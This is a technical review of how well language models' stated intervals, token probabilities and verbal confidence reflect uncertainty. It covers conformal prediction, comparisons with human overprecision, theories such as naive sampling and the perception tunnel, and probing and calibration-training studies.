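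The effort setting can also affect which questions a model answers. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid answer to 89% of the population questions because it used up its allowance before replying. At high effort it answered all of them, so its coverage at the two settings was measured on different sets of questions.

Larger and newer models usually have better coverage. On the population questions, Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained 42.6% of the true figures, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's contained only 9.5%. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

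A model's coverage can improve without the model becoming more aware of its uncertainty, because intervals of a given width contain the true value more often when the guesses they surround are more accurate. In the river example, the errors had a standard deviation of 200 km and the 90% intervals covered 59% of the true lengths. If the standard deviation fell to 150 km and the intervals stayed the same width, coverage would rise to 73%.

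In Vivalt's study, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the same 1,459 results, and GPT-5.1's mean squared error was about 22% higher than that of the other two. If all three had given equally wide intervals and their errors were normally distributed, the larger error would have lowered GPT-5.1's coverage from 80% to about 75%. Its actual coverage was 65%, so its intervals were probably also too narrow.

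In the forecasting test, letting models search for news articles improved the intervals of two weaker models, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2, the most, and made less difference to the leading commercial models. GPT-5.1's intervals covered 74.6% of answers when it did its own searching, slightly less than when it received background information. Coverage was about 86% on questions where a model searched once and 65% where it searched five times, probably because models search more on hard questions.

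Hobor and colleagues also tested web search, but measured its effect on the estimates and not on coverage. Search raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's median error fell by about half, but not statistically significantly. The experiment used only 25 questions from each dataset.

### Widening intervals with conformal prediction

If a model's intervals are consistently too narrow, a researcher can widen them. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for calculating how much to widen them, using questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues applied a standard version of it.

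The researcher first collects the model's intervals $[L_i, U_i]$ for $n$ calibration questions and compares them with the true answers $y_i$. Each question gets a score:

$$s_i = \max(L_i - y_i,\; y_i - U_i).$$

If the truth lies outside the interval, the score is its distance from the nearest bound. If the truth lies inside, the score is negative. The researcher then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the one at position

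$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil,$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the requested probability and the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is $q$, every new interval becomes $[L - q,\; U + q]$.

Suppose a model has given 80% intervals for the lengths of nine rivers, and the sorted scores are −60, −40, −30, −10, 20, 50, 90, 150 and 400 km. The intervals contained the true length for only four rivers. Since $k$ is 8, $q$ is 150 km, and the researcher widens each new interval by 150 km at each end.

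The method relies on the assumption of exchangeability, which means that the order of the questions carries no information. If the tenth river comes from the same random draw as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the widened interval contains the true value. The argument does not depend on how the model produced its interval or on whether its errors follow a normal distribution.

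On the Science Olympiad questions, this correction brought the commercial models' coverage close to the requested level. It also improved their average interval score by 25% for 90% intervals and by 59% for 99% intervals, so the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width.

The starting interval can also run from a low to a high percentile of a model's repeated answers. *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?* (2026) found that these intervals were also overconfident when models estimated sidewalk dimensions from photographs, and corrected them in the same way. If the original intervals are too wide, $q$ is negative and the correction narrows them.

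Adding a fixed amount makes little sense when some answers are percentages and others are salaries. Hobor and colleagues therefore divided each error by the width of the model's interval. If the model's estimate is $\hat{y}$ and its interval runs from $l$ to $u$, the corrected interval is

$$[\hat{y} - q(u-l),\; \hat{y} + q(u-l)].$$

This brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and dataset. The value of $q$ was typically between 2 and 5. The researchers describe this as making the intervals two to five times as wide, but the formula adds $q$ times the original width on each side of the estimate, so the corrected intervals are four to ten times as wide. The coverage figures support the larger numbers. If errors are normally distributed, intervals that must be widened four to ten times to reach 95% coverage would originally cover between 16% and 38% of answers,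 close to the reported range of 9% to 44%.

For a 95% interval, the correction also needs at least 19 calibration questions, more than the minimum of 15 that Hobor and colleagues recommend. With fewer than 19, $k$ exceeds the number of scores, and only an infinitely wide interval would guarantee 95% coverage. Each dataset had 100 questions, about 30 of which were used for calibration. With 30 scores, $k$ is 30, so the single worst miss determines the width of every new interval.

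Exchangeability can fail when the questions change, for example if a researcher calibrates on one year's economy and forecasts the next year's. It can also fail when the model changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested the effect of model changes on multiple-choice questions, where conformal prediction produces a set of options instead of a range. When four models were calibrated and tested under the same settings, coverage was within two percentage points of the 70% target. When the settings differed, average coverage fell to between 48% and 55%, with 39% in the worst mismatch.

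Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all questions, so a corrected model's intervals could contain the true value for nearly all small quantities and far fewer large ones. Coverage also trades off against width. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) compared several versions of the method on models that grade texts. The versions that consistently reached 90% coverage gave the widest intervals, while some of the narrower ones often covered less than 85%.

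A corrected interval is useful for making decisions, but it provides little information about what the model believed. The extra width comes from the model's errors on other questions, and the same calculation would work for a model that could not assess its own uncertainty.

### Does the human bias appear in models?

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Saying that models share this habit could mean that their intervals miss the true value too often, that their intervals look worse calibrated than other formats on the same questions, or that the bias shrinks when a model judges an interval instead of producing it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

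Models' intervals usually miss the true value more often than the requested confidence level implies. This holds for estimation, population statistics, forecasting and data analysis, and for models from several companies. The pattern is strongest when researchers ask for 90% confidence or more. The economics forecasts and the labour-market distributions are exceptions. Some misses may also come from misread units or an unclear request rather than overconfidence.

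The claim that intervals look worse than other formats has much less support. The most direct evidence comes from Epstein and colleagues, who compared intervals that GPT-4o-mini wrote with intervals they built from its token probabilities. The table gives coverage and the interval score; a lower interval score is better.

| Requested | Coverage, written | Coverage, built from tokens | Score, written | Score, built from tokens |
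| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Intervals built from token probabilities had much better coverage at every level, but a worse interval score at 90%. They must therefore have been wider, had larger remaining misses, or both. They were probably too wide, because the score counts the whole range from the lowest to the highest power of ten included. One unlikely outlier can stretch the interval across many values to which the model assigned low probability.

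The two intervals may reflect different estimates as well as different ways of expressing uncertainty, because the prompt for written intervals allowed brief reasoning, while the token method used only the start of a reply that had to be a whole number. The researchers also describe adjusting the temperature on the training questions to improve the score, but elsewhere they present the method as needing no such data. It is unclear whether the published coverage includes this adjustment. If it does, the token method had some of the same advantage as conformal prediction.

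The comparison covers one small model and one set of questions, which is a narrow basis for a general claim, and it leaves out the formats in which people do well. None of these interval studies asked models for the probability that the same quantities lay above or below various thresholds. Even if a study did this and found better calibration, the improvement would have to be larger than the difference a single belief produced in the river example.

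Some evidence also suggests that format does not have a strong effect. Renda and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini for distributions in different ways, including as curve parameters and as five percentiles, and found no important difference in accuracy or calibration. But these two formats are quite similar, since both make the model describe a whole distribution.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the bias shrinks when a model judges an interval it produced earlier. In the closest test, Bahaj and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini several of its own earlier intervals for a question, presented as answers from a group of people, each with its confidence level. The model had to choose the best interval and then propose a new one.

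Giving the model three intervals to choose from didn't help. The ones it chose covered 18% of the answers on company accounts, 61% in medicine and 68% on MMLU, almost exactly the same as before. The newly proposed intervals did worse, covering 15%, 51% and 59%. But the model never stated how likely an interval was to contain the truth, so we can't tell whether its confidence would have dropped. A proper test would leave out the original confidence levels and ask for a probability for each interval. It would also vary who appears to have written the interval, because models in the experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own.

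### Why human and model coverage can't be compared directly

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% intervals contained the truth 79% of the time, compared with less than half the time for people's intervals in the classic experiments. The model may be less overprecise, but the questions were also different, and the choice of questions can affect coverage more than the choice of who answers them. For example, GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals covered 19% of the answers on company accounts and 68% on MMLU.

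Models can also recall many facts exactly, which raises their overall coverage. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions in a test, and its 90% intervals always contain the truth on those. On the rest, they contain it 45% of the time, about as often as people's do. The model's overall coverage would be 78%, far above the human figure, even though it is just as overprecise when it is unsure. A fair comparison has to give people and models the same questions and instructions, and report results separately for questions where the answer is uncertain.

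In April 2026, Don Moore, one of the psychologists who defined overprecision, announced an experiment that may provide such a comparison. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) asks both people and models for belief distributions and measures each distribution's mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between its values and its centre. A person or model is overprecise if the reported distribution has a smaller deviation than the true one. The announcement is on a site where researchers collect predictions about studies, and no results appear to be public yet.

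A lucky or unlucky outcome can't affect this measure, but a distribution can have the right spread and still be overprecise if its centre is wrong. Soll, Palley and colleagues argue in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people make this kind of error, knowing that they are unsure where the distribution lies but not spreading out their probabilities enough to allow for it. A model that had learned the usual spread of a quantity but not its average could match the true deviation and still be far too confident.

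The format may also affect the people in the study. Hu and Simmons found that filling in a belief distribution usually made people more confident in their predictions. If it changes a model's confidence by a different amount, part of any gap between people and the model would come from the format.

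## Theories of why the formats disagree

Most explanations of these results cover only one format. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why people give narrow intervals, and one group has proposed another for language models. Separate explanations exist for token probabilities and for stated probabilities. Many of these explanations predict numbers that can be compared with published results.

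### A few remembered cases

Hansson and colleagues explain the human results with a model called naive sampling. Asked about Burma's population, a person recalls the populations of a few other Asian countries and treats them as representative of all of Asia. The person reads this sample correctly but doesn't allow for how small it is.

A small sample is a fair guide to some questions. Suppose a person is given a range of 25 to 60 million, and one of the four countries they recall falls inside it, so they answer 25%. That may be far off for a single question, but such errors roughly cancel out over many questions.

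Producing a range is harder. To give a 50% interval, the person uses the middle half of the sample of four cases. A sample this small usually misses the extremes, so the interval is too narrow. Even if its centre is right, it contains only 39% of the population instead of 50%. The centre is usually somewhat wrong too, which lowers the figure to 34%.

There is a simple formula for someone who gives the full range of the sample as a 100% interval. If the target comes from the same random draw as the $n$ recalled cases, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places when all of them are ranked by size. It falls outside the range only if it comes first or last, so the coverage is

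$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

This gives 50% for three cases, 60% for four and 75% for seven. Hansson and colleagues also got about 50% for three cases in a simulation with real countries. In earlier experiments, people's 100% intervals often contained about 40% of the true values, which would mean they recalled only two or three cases.

In Hansson and colleagues' model, judging someone else's interval reduces overconfidence because the judge recalls a new sample of countries. The model predicts almost no overconfidence among judges, but those in the experiment were overconfident by about 10 percentage points. Hansson and colleagues suggest that this happened because judges and producers recalled some of the same countries. A judge who recalled the same four countries as the producer would find two of them inside the producer's 50% interval and answer 50%.

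Soll and colleagues later asked people for whole distributions of everyday quantities, such as commute times in Philadelphia, and the results challenge part of this account. If people relied on small samples, their distributions should have been narrower than the real ones, but they were roughly as wide. People erred by not widening them further to allow for being unsure where the real distribution lay. With a sample of four cases, a misplaced centre alone would reduce the coverage of a 50% interval only to about 45%. It therefore can't explain severe overconfidence unless people misjudge the centre by much more than they would from relying on such a sample.

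### Random error in the bounds

People can look overconfident even if their intervals have the right width on average. Soll and Klayman illustrate this with an 80% interval for a date concerning Charles Darwin. An interval ten years too narrow has a 66% chance of containing the true date, and one ten years too wide has an 89% chance. The average is about 78%, slightly below the requested 80%. The errors don't cancel because the values lost by narrowing an interval are closer to the centre, and so more likely, than the values gained by widening it.

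Larger errors have a larger effect. Suppose half of a person's 90% intervals are 50% too narrow and the rest are 50% too wide. If the beliefs are normal distributions, the intervals will contain the truth 79% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same coverage on the forecasting questions, so that figure alone doesn't show that its intervals were too narrow on average.

Soll and Klayman separate bias from this kind of noise with a ratio. For each question, let $e_i$ be the average error that the interval implies, $m_i$ the person's middle estimate and $y_i$ the true value. The ratio is

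$$M = \frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i |y_i - m_i|}.$$

For a normal distribution, $e_i$ is about 0.31 times the width of an 80% interval. The Darwin figures fit a correct interval 40 years wide, which implies an average error of 12.4 years. Intervals of 30 and 50 years imply average errors of 9.3 and 15.6 years, which also average 12.4, so the errors in width cancel out and the ratio stays at 1. A ratio below 1 means that the intervals are too narrow on average for the errors people make.

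Researchers would need a language model's interval, its separate best estimate and the true answer for each question to calculate this ratio. They would have to assume a shape for the distribution and put the answers on a common scale, such as logarithms, so that a few huge numbers don't dominate. Repeating each question in new conversations would show how much the bounds vary by chance. Random errors in the centre don't cancel out in this ratio because they make the observed misses larger.

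### Regression to the mean

Michael and colleagues attribute the overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones largely to regression to the mean, because confidence only partly follows changes in difficulty.

Suppose a model has only a rough idea of how difficult each question is and gives the best probability it can. Let $r$ be the correlation between its confidence and its true chance of success. When the true chance falls by one point, confidence falls by only $r^2$ points on average, and overconfidence rises by

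$$1-r^2$$

points. In the life-expectancy test, the average correlation was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for ordinary chat models. The formula predicts slopes of 0.12 and 0.77, and the reported averages were 0.17 and 0.73. The check is rough because these are averages over several models, but it supports the explanation.

A model can therefore show this pattern even if it makes the best use of what it knows. Even if its 70% claims came true 70% of the time, it would still look overconfident on questions picked for being hard. But regression doesn't explain why the chat models' confidence averaged 13.7 points above their chance of success over the whole test.

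Formats can disagree if one makes the questions harder than another does. An interval test fixes the confidence at, say, 90%, so the model has to give wider intervals for harder questions. If it doesn't widen them enough, coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true answer, will be lowest on the hardest questions. GPT-4o-mini had this problem, with much lower coverage on company accounts than on general exam questions.

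### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose that a language model has a full probability distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it each time it gives an interval. They call this the perception tunnel. The slice starts at a random point and contains a share $\beta$ of the total probability, and the model treats it as the whole distribution.

Mark each value by the share of the full distribution below it. A slice that starts at $I$ then runs from $I$ to $I+\beta$. For an interval with requested probability $1-\alpha$, the model leaves out $\alpha/2$ of the slice at each end. The bounds are therefore at

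$$I+\frac{\alpha\beta}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad I+\beta\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right),$$

and the probability between them is $\beta(1-\alpha)$. If the full distribution is well calibrated, this is also the coverage. (One line of the published proof has $(1-\alpha)/\beta$ instead, which must be a slip, because it can exceed 100%.)

The next table compares the prediction for $\beta = 0.65$ with GPT-4o-mini's coverage on the Science Olympiad questions.

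| Requested | Predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% |

The predictions are close, but three data points are weak confirmation, especially when $\beta$ comes from the same data. With 500 test questions, each observed figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A constant coverage of 62% fits the three results better than the tunnel does.

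Other results for GPT-4o-mini are harder to reconcile with the theory. Coverage should be 58% higher for 95% intervals than for 60% ones. In Bahaj and colleagues' tests, coverage was 60% at both levels on medical questions and fell from 69% to 67% on general exam questions. Exact recall may explain part of this, because an answer the model knows will fall inside its interval at any requested level.

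Results from newer models fit the theory better. Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage fell further below the requested level as that level rose, which the tunnel theory predicts. If a model's belief were a normal distribution that was too narrow, the shortfall would shrink as these levels rose. For example, intervals with 70% of the right width would fall short by 17 points at the 80% level, 15 at 90% and 12 at 95%. But occasional very large errors could also make the shortfall grow.

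Coverage alone can't distinguish the tunnel from naive sampling. If the recalled cases come from an evenly spread population, naive sampling predicts a coverage of

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}(1-\alpha).$$

This is the tunnel formula with $\beta = (n-1)/(n+1)$. A $\beta$ of 0.65 corresponds to between four and five recalled cases.

Under the tunnel theory, the bounds also vary when a question is repeated, because each slice starts at a different point. For a 90% interval, a researcher can collect many replies, then take the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that, if the theory is right, these two points approach the bounds of the full distribution, whatever the value of $\beta$.

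In the closest available test, Bahaj and colleagues combined nine of GPT-4o-mini's intervals by taking the lowest and highest bounds. If the requested levels averaged 80%, the tunnel theory predicts that the combined intervals would cover about 80% of answers on both company accounts and general exam questions. They covered 55% on company accounts and 85% on exam questions. The low figure for company accounts suggests that the model's full distribution was badly wrong, which the tunnel theory doesn't explain.

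Epstein and colleagues describe a similar effect in written reasoning. A model might reach different answers by different lines of reasoning, but each reply follows only one. The model's probabilities after that reasoning no longer reflect the other lines, so they are too concentrated. Averaging over several attempts restores the lost uncertainty. But reasoning can also improve the answer, so the theory doesn't imply that models should reason less.

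### Ranges that are useful to a listener

People may also prefer narrow ranges because they are more useful. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, argue that speakers balance being right against being informative. In an earlier study, they asked people to compare two estimates of the number of United Nations members, which was then 159. About 90% preferred "140–150" to "50–300", although only the wider range contained the answer. Speakers also have an incentive to be precise, because listeners notice a vague answer immediately but may not discover an error until much later.

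If people choose the width of a range by how useful it is, the confidence level they are asked for should make little difference. Yaniv and Foster gave the same 42 questions to three groups of about 44 people each. One group chose ranges suitable for a casual conversation, which contained the truth 55% of the time. Another gave 95% intervals, which contained it 43% of the time, and the third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error, which contained it 45% of the time. The 95% intervals were not significantly wider than the other groups' ranges. To reach 95% coverage, the median person asked for 95% intervals would have had to make every interval 17 times as wide.

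Random error in the width is unlikely to explain intervals this narrow. The typical error in the 95% group was slightly larger than the interval's full width, but with calibrated normal beliefs it would be about a sixth of that width. Still, people gave wider intervals when their errors were larger, so a listener could use the width as a rough guide to the likely error.

People in the experiment by Hansson and colleagues widened their intervals when asked for higher confidence, although each person worked at three levels, which may have drawn attention to the requested level. The idea that people ignore it therefore seems too strong.

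Language models learn from people who have reputations to protect, and their training may reward precise answers. GPT-4o-mini's nearly constant coverage fits this account. GPT-5.4 responded somewhat more to the requested confidence level, but its coverage fell by only 7 points when the prompt named none. Much of its interval width therefore seems to come from a default for what range is reasonable.

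### The probability of a wording and of a claim

Because a model splits its token probabilities between different wordings of the same answer, the probability that it will make a claim $c$ is the sum over all the wordings $w$:

$$P(c) = \sum_{w \in W(c)} P(w).$$

A model's probability for an answer is spread across the different ways of wording it, so a researcher who scores a single wording measures only part of the total. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water, where the best listed option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give much more probability to "bathtub", which isn't listed, and so rank "puddle" above "whirlpool bath". Similarly, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" first when the other option was "U.S. of A."

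*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures how much probability an answer loses to unlisted synonyms by subtracting the probability of the listed wording from the total for all its wordings. It also explains when this loss can't change the model's choice. If the two most likely options have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and everything outside the list has 10%, the second option would still trail even if it gained the full 10%.

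Holtzman and colleagues correct for rare wordings by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is". This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33% to 58% on one set of science questions, but lowered it from 74% to 63% on another. The ratio can be greater than 1, so it is a score for choosing between answers rather than a probability.

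Even when summed over every wording of a claim, token probabilities give only the probability that the model will make the claim, which can differ from the probability that the claim is true. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who wants to predict as many tosses correctly as possible should say "heads" every time. A good predictor would therefore give the word "heads" a probability of 100%, although the chance of heads is 60%. Wagner and Abend argue that much of the reported overconfidence in token probabilities comes from confusing these two quantities.

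Training with rewards can push a model towards its best guess in this way. Developers usually reward good replies but penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier output distribution $p_0$. If $r(y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the best new distribution is

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the model originally gives "heads" 60% and "tails" 40%, the reward for each answer equals its chance of being right, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. After training, the probability of "heads" rises to 92%, although the model has learned nothing new about the coin.

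The two effects shift token probabilities in opposite directions, and Kim and Kang's results fit both. Token probabilities were usually too low after a bare question, which allowed many wordings of the answer, but too high for every model and dataset when the prompt asked for a short guess and its probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-training made the probabilities of answer letters less calibrated, even though accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points. A sharpened distribution would also explain why raising the temperature largely corrected the models' calibration in Kadavath and colleagues' tests.

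Token probabilities can still be useful. A base model can be well calibrated on multiple-choice answer letters, because its training penalises probabilities that don't match how often each letter follows the question. When those letters come from reliable answer keys, the probability the model gives a letter should be close to the probability that the answer is correct.

### Learning to sound confident

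Wagner and Abend recommend stated probabilities because these refer directly to the claim, but they acknowledge that the numbers current models state are often poorly calibrated. Models may be imitating people, who also favour round numbers and often sound sure when they are wrong. A model can learn that "90%" is a normal reply to a request for confidence without learning when 90% is justified.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for signs of this in models with public training data. For each stated probability, they retrieved ten training texts similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for confidence and the reply. They then estimated each text's influence on the stated probability by comparing the changes to the model's word representations that would make the text more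 likely with those that would make the model's reply more likely. Closer matches indicate greater estimated influence.

Texts about the question had more influence than general examples of stating confidence in 44% of comparisons for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 59% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model therefore seemed to rely more on the general examples. These figures are estimates, since the researchers did not retrain the models without the texts. A text about the question may also supply a fact without teaching the model how sure to be of it.

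Training rewards may make the problem worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models, which score replies during training, often gave higher scores to confident replies whether or not they were correct. Michael and colleagues suggest that human raters' preference for confident answers could have the same effect.

This account predicts that post-training should raise stated confidence and worsen calibration. Calibration did get worse in the multiple-choice tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, but the ECE for stated percentages was already nearly two-thirds as high in the base models as it was after post-training, so training rewards can't be the only cause of the miscalibration. Post-training also raised ECE much more in the smaller Llama model (from 0.348 to 0.649) than in the larger one (from 0.173 to 0.214).

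### Where the predictions differ

Two experiments could help decide between the explanations for narrow intervals. One is to ask a model for intervals at several confidence levels, and the other is to have it judge its own 90% intervals in new conversations. The table lists the predictions, assuming that the model's full belief is calibrated and that it honestly reports its judgement of the interval.

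| Account | Coverage at higher requested levels | Probability given to its own 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive sampling | Rises, but stays well below the request | Close to actual coverage if it recalls new cases; about 90% if it recalls the same ones |
| Random error in the width | Rises, and stays fairly close to the request | Below 90% for narrow intervals and above 90% for wide ones |
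| Perception tunnel ($\beta = 0.65$) | Rises from 39% at the 60% level to 62% at the 95% level | About 77%, with actual coverage of 58.5% |
| Informativeness | Changes little | Close to actual coverage |

The tunnel theory predicts 77% because the model would judge the interval using a different part of its beliefs, which only partly overlaps with the one it used before. Judging would therefore remove only some of the overconfidence. If imitation or training rewards determine the stated probability, the model could give a high probability to almost any interval, so researchers should also include intervals that are clearly too narrow.

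If the informativeness account is right, a model should also give wider intervals when the prompt says that only a scoring program will read them. The prompt would have to explain the scoring rule, because a program that counted only coverage would reward uselessly wide intervals. Researchers could test the effect of training rewards by giving a model the same questions before and after post-training. If the rewards favour confident answers, the intervals should be narrower after post-training, even where the model's estimates are no more accurate.

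## Evidence from internal states, training and behaviour on which format shows real uncertainty

The theories explain why different formats might give different estimates of a model's uncertainty, but not which estimate to trust. That depends on which of at least four meanings of "real uncertainty" is intended.

A model's real uncertainty can mean the spread of answers it would give if asked the same question many times. The best argument for this meaning is that it needs little interpretation, because the output distribution generates every reply and anyone who can run the model can sample from it. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, agreement among samples also ranked answers better than stated confidence did.

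Real uncertainty can mean the information a researcher can decode from activations, the numbers a network passes from layer to layer as it processes text. A model computes these before it writes anything, so a habit of writing round numbers or sounding sure has not yet distorted them.

A model's real uncertainty can mean the confidence it acts on, for example when it chooses whether to answer a question or ask for help. Economists and philosophers have long defined a person's degree of belief by the bets that person would accept. If a model reports 95% confidence but declines to answer, the refusal is what affects the user.

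There may be no single underlying uncertainty that all the formats measure. Ordinary training does not force a model's replies to different prompts to be consistent. For example, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models gave the same answer more confidence when it appeared to be their own than when it appeared to be a user's.

A model can easily be uncertain in one of these senses but not another. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, its answers have no spread, but its activations might still distinguish that answer from a right one, and it might decline to answer if the prompt allowed it.

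### When the prompt states the odds

If the output distribution shows what a model believes, it should at least match odds given in the prompt. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested this on twelve models. In one example, a boy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the text stops just before the colour of the marble he takes. The probability that the next word is "red" should be about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

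This can't be explained by probability being split across different spellings, because the researchers added up the probabilities of the common spellings of each colour. They also told the post-trained models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text. Like the person in Wagner and Abend's example who always calls heads, GPT-4o might still have been giving its best guess, since red is very slightly more likely.

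However, a best guess can't explain the effects of word order. When the prompt mentioned purple marbles first and white ones second, GPT-4o-mini gave most of the probability to purple in all 100 examples, even though half of them had more white marbles. When white came first, the model usually favoured the more numerous colour. Llama 3.1 8B often favoured whichever colour came second. A rule that gives 70% to the more numerous option did better than every model, both on the marbles and on similar word problems.

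Base models gave the two colours a combined probability of only 30% to 54%, because many other words could come next. Post-training raised this total but concentrated it on one colour. After post-training, the models' distributions on the marble problems had less than half the entropy (a measure of spread) of the true odds.

The spread of a model's answers depends on more than the odds, even when the model doesn't need to estimate them. A researcher who treats that spread as the model's belief would have to conclude that mentioning purple marbles first makes GPT-4o-mini believe they are more likely to be drawn. However, these models date from 2024 or earlier, and a factual question differs from a random draw.

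### Finding the spread before the model answers

A probe is a small program trained to predict something from a model's activations. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested whether probes could predict the spread of a model's numeric answers before it wrote any digits.

They gave Llama 2 7B sequences of numbers and had it predict the next number 100 times for each sequence. The probes received only the activations at the end of the sequence, from the last eight layers. They learned to predict seven points of the distribution of answers, including its 5th and 95th percentiles. For the percentile at level $\tau$, a prediction $q$ and a sampled answer $y$, the training loss was

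$$L_\tau(q, y) = \max\{\tau(y-q),\ (1-\tau)(q-y)\}.$$

At the 95th percentile, the quantile loss is 0.95 times the amount by which the sample exceeds the prediction, or 0.05 times the amount by which it falls short. The prediction with the lowest average loss is therefore the number that 95% of the samples fall below. Each probe predicted the order of magnitude separately from the scaled value to stop large numbers from dominating.

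On new artificial sequences, the probes' 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's own sampled answers. This test does not compare the intervals with the true next number, so it does not measure calibration. A perfect probe for the overprecise belief in the river example would score 90% on it, although its intervals would contain the truth only 59% of the time.

Piskorz and colleagues used the true next number only to check single predictions. The probe's mean squared error was 0.0562, almost the same as the 0.0555 for the average of the model's samples, so the probe reproduced the model's predictions well, including their errors.

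The probes were less reliable on unfamiliar data. On real series such as birth records and passenger numbers, the probe's 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's answers when it had been trained on sequences from the same datasets. They contained 82.1% when the datasets were new to the probe, and 67.7% when it had been trained only on artificial sequences. A badly fitting probe could therefore make a model look more or less certain than it is.

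The study supports one assumption of the perception-tunnel theory, that a model has a full distribution before it writes an interval. A direct test of the theory would be to have the same model write 90% intervals for these sequences and check whether they are narrower than the distribution the probe finds.

### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

A model could compute its confidence only when prompted for it, or earlier, while it writes the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by altering activations at different positions in the text and blocking the flow of information between them. They found that the model gathered information from the answer's tokens, stored it at the first position after the answer, and retrieved it to write the confidence.

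The stored information explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates the quality of its answer and doesn't just report how fluently it produced the words. But information can affect the confidence a model states without indicating whether its answer is right. In Kim and Kang's tests, confidence was higher for the familiar form of a correct answer than for another accepted form. A similar effect could explain some of the variation here.

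*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small group of components in each model, which stayed much the same across datasets. When the researchers substituted other answers, these components responded to whichever answer was present, largely regardless of whether it was correct. Adjusting only the ten most important components improved calibration considerably. Kim and Kang cite Seo and colleagues (2026), who similarly found that stated confidence can be largely independent of the answer.

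Output-only experiments can show the same pattern. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six current models on one narrow task about the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether a reply was right or tended to be higher when the reply was wrong. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between the models, so stated confidence depended mainly on which model gave it.

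The two accounts of the mechanism are compatible. A network could store a partly informative evaluation next to the answer, but be strongly biased towards high values when it writes its confidence as a number. Stated confidence would then carry some information on most tasks, as the better AUROC figures suggest, and little or none on tasks where the evaluation is poor.

### Training one format and testing another

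If every format draws on one internal state, training a model to report its confidence well in one format might improve its calibration in the others. A lack of improvement would not rule out a shared state, because training might change only how the model converts that state into a written number. Improvement would not prove that the state is shared either, since training might teach the model to recognise hard questions, which would help in any format.

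Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained three open models on only 2,000 examples each, using a version of the Brier score for written numbers. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model writes the confidence $i/N$, and let $z$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(z - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

As with the ordinary Brier score, the model scores best by reporting its true chance of being right, or the nearest available number. If that chance is two in three and the scale is in percentages, the model should put all its probability on "67". A perfectly trained model would therefore have no spread over the confidence tokens, however unsure it was of its answer.

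Training reduced average ECE over five datasets from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral. Although the training used numbers, it also helped when the models had to reply "high", "medium" or "low". Average AUROC with these labels rose from 0.57 to 0.65 for Llama, from 0.55 to 0.63 for Qwen and from 0.52 to 0.66 for Ministral. However, the prompt defined each label as a range of percentages, so a model could have chosen a number and converted it to a label.

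In a less constrained test, the Llama model was told only to express its uncertainty, and GPT-4o converted phrases such as "fairly certain" into percentages. Training lowered ECE from 0.191 to 0.148 and raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.68. This is better evidence of transfer, though verbal hedges and percentages are both forms of stated confidence.

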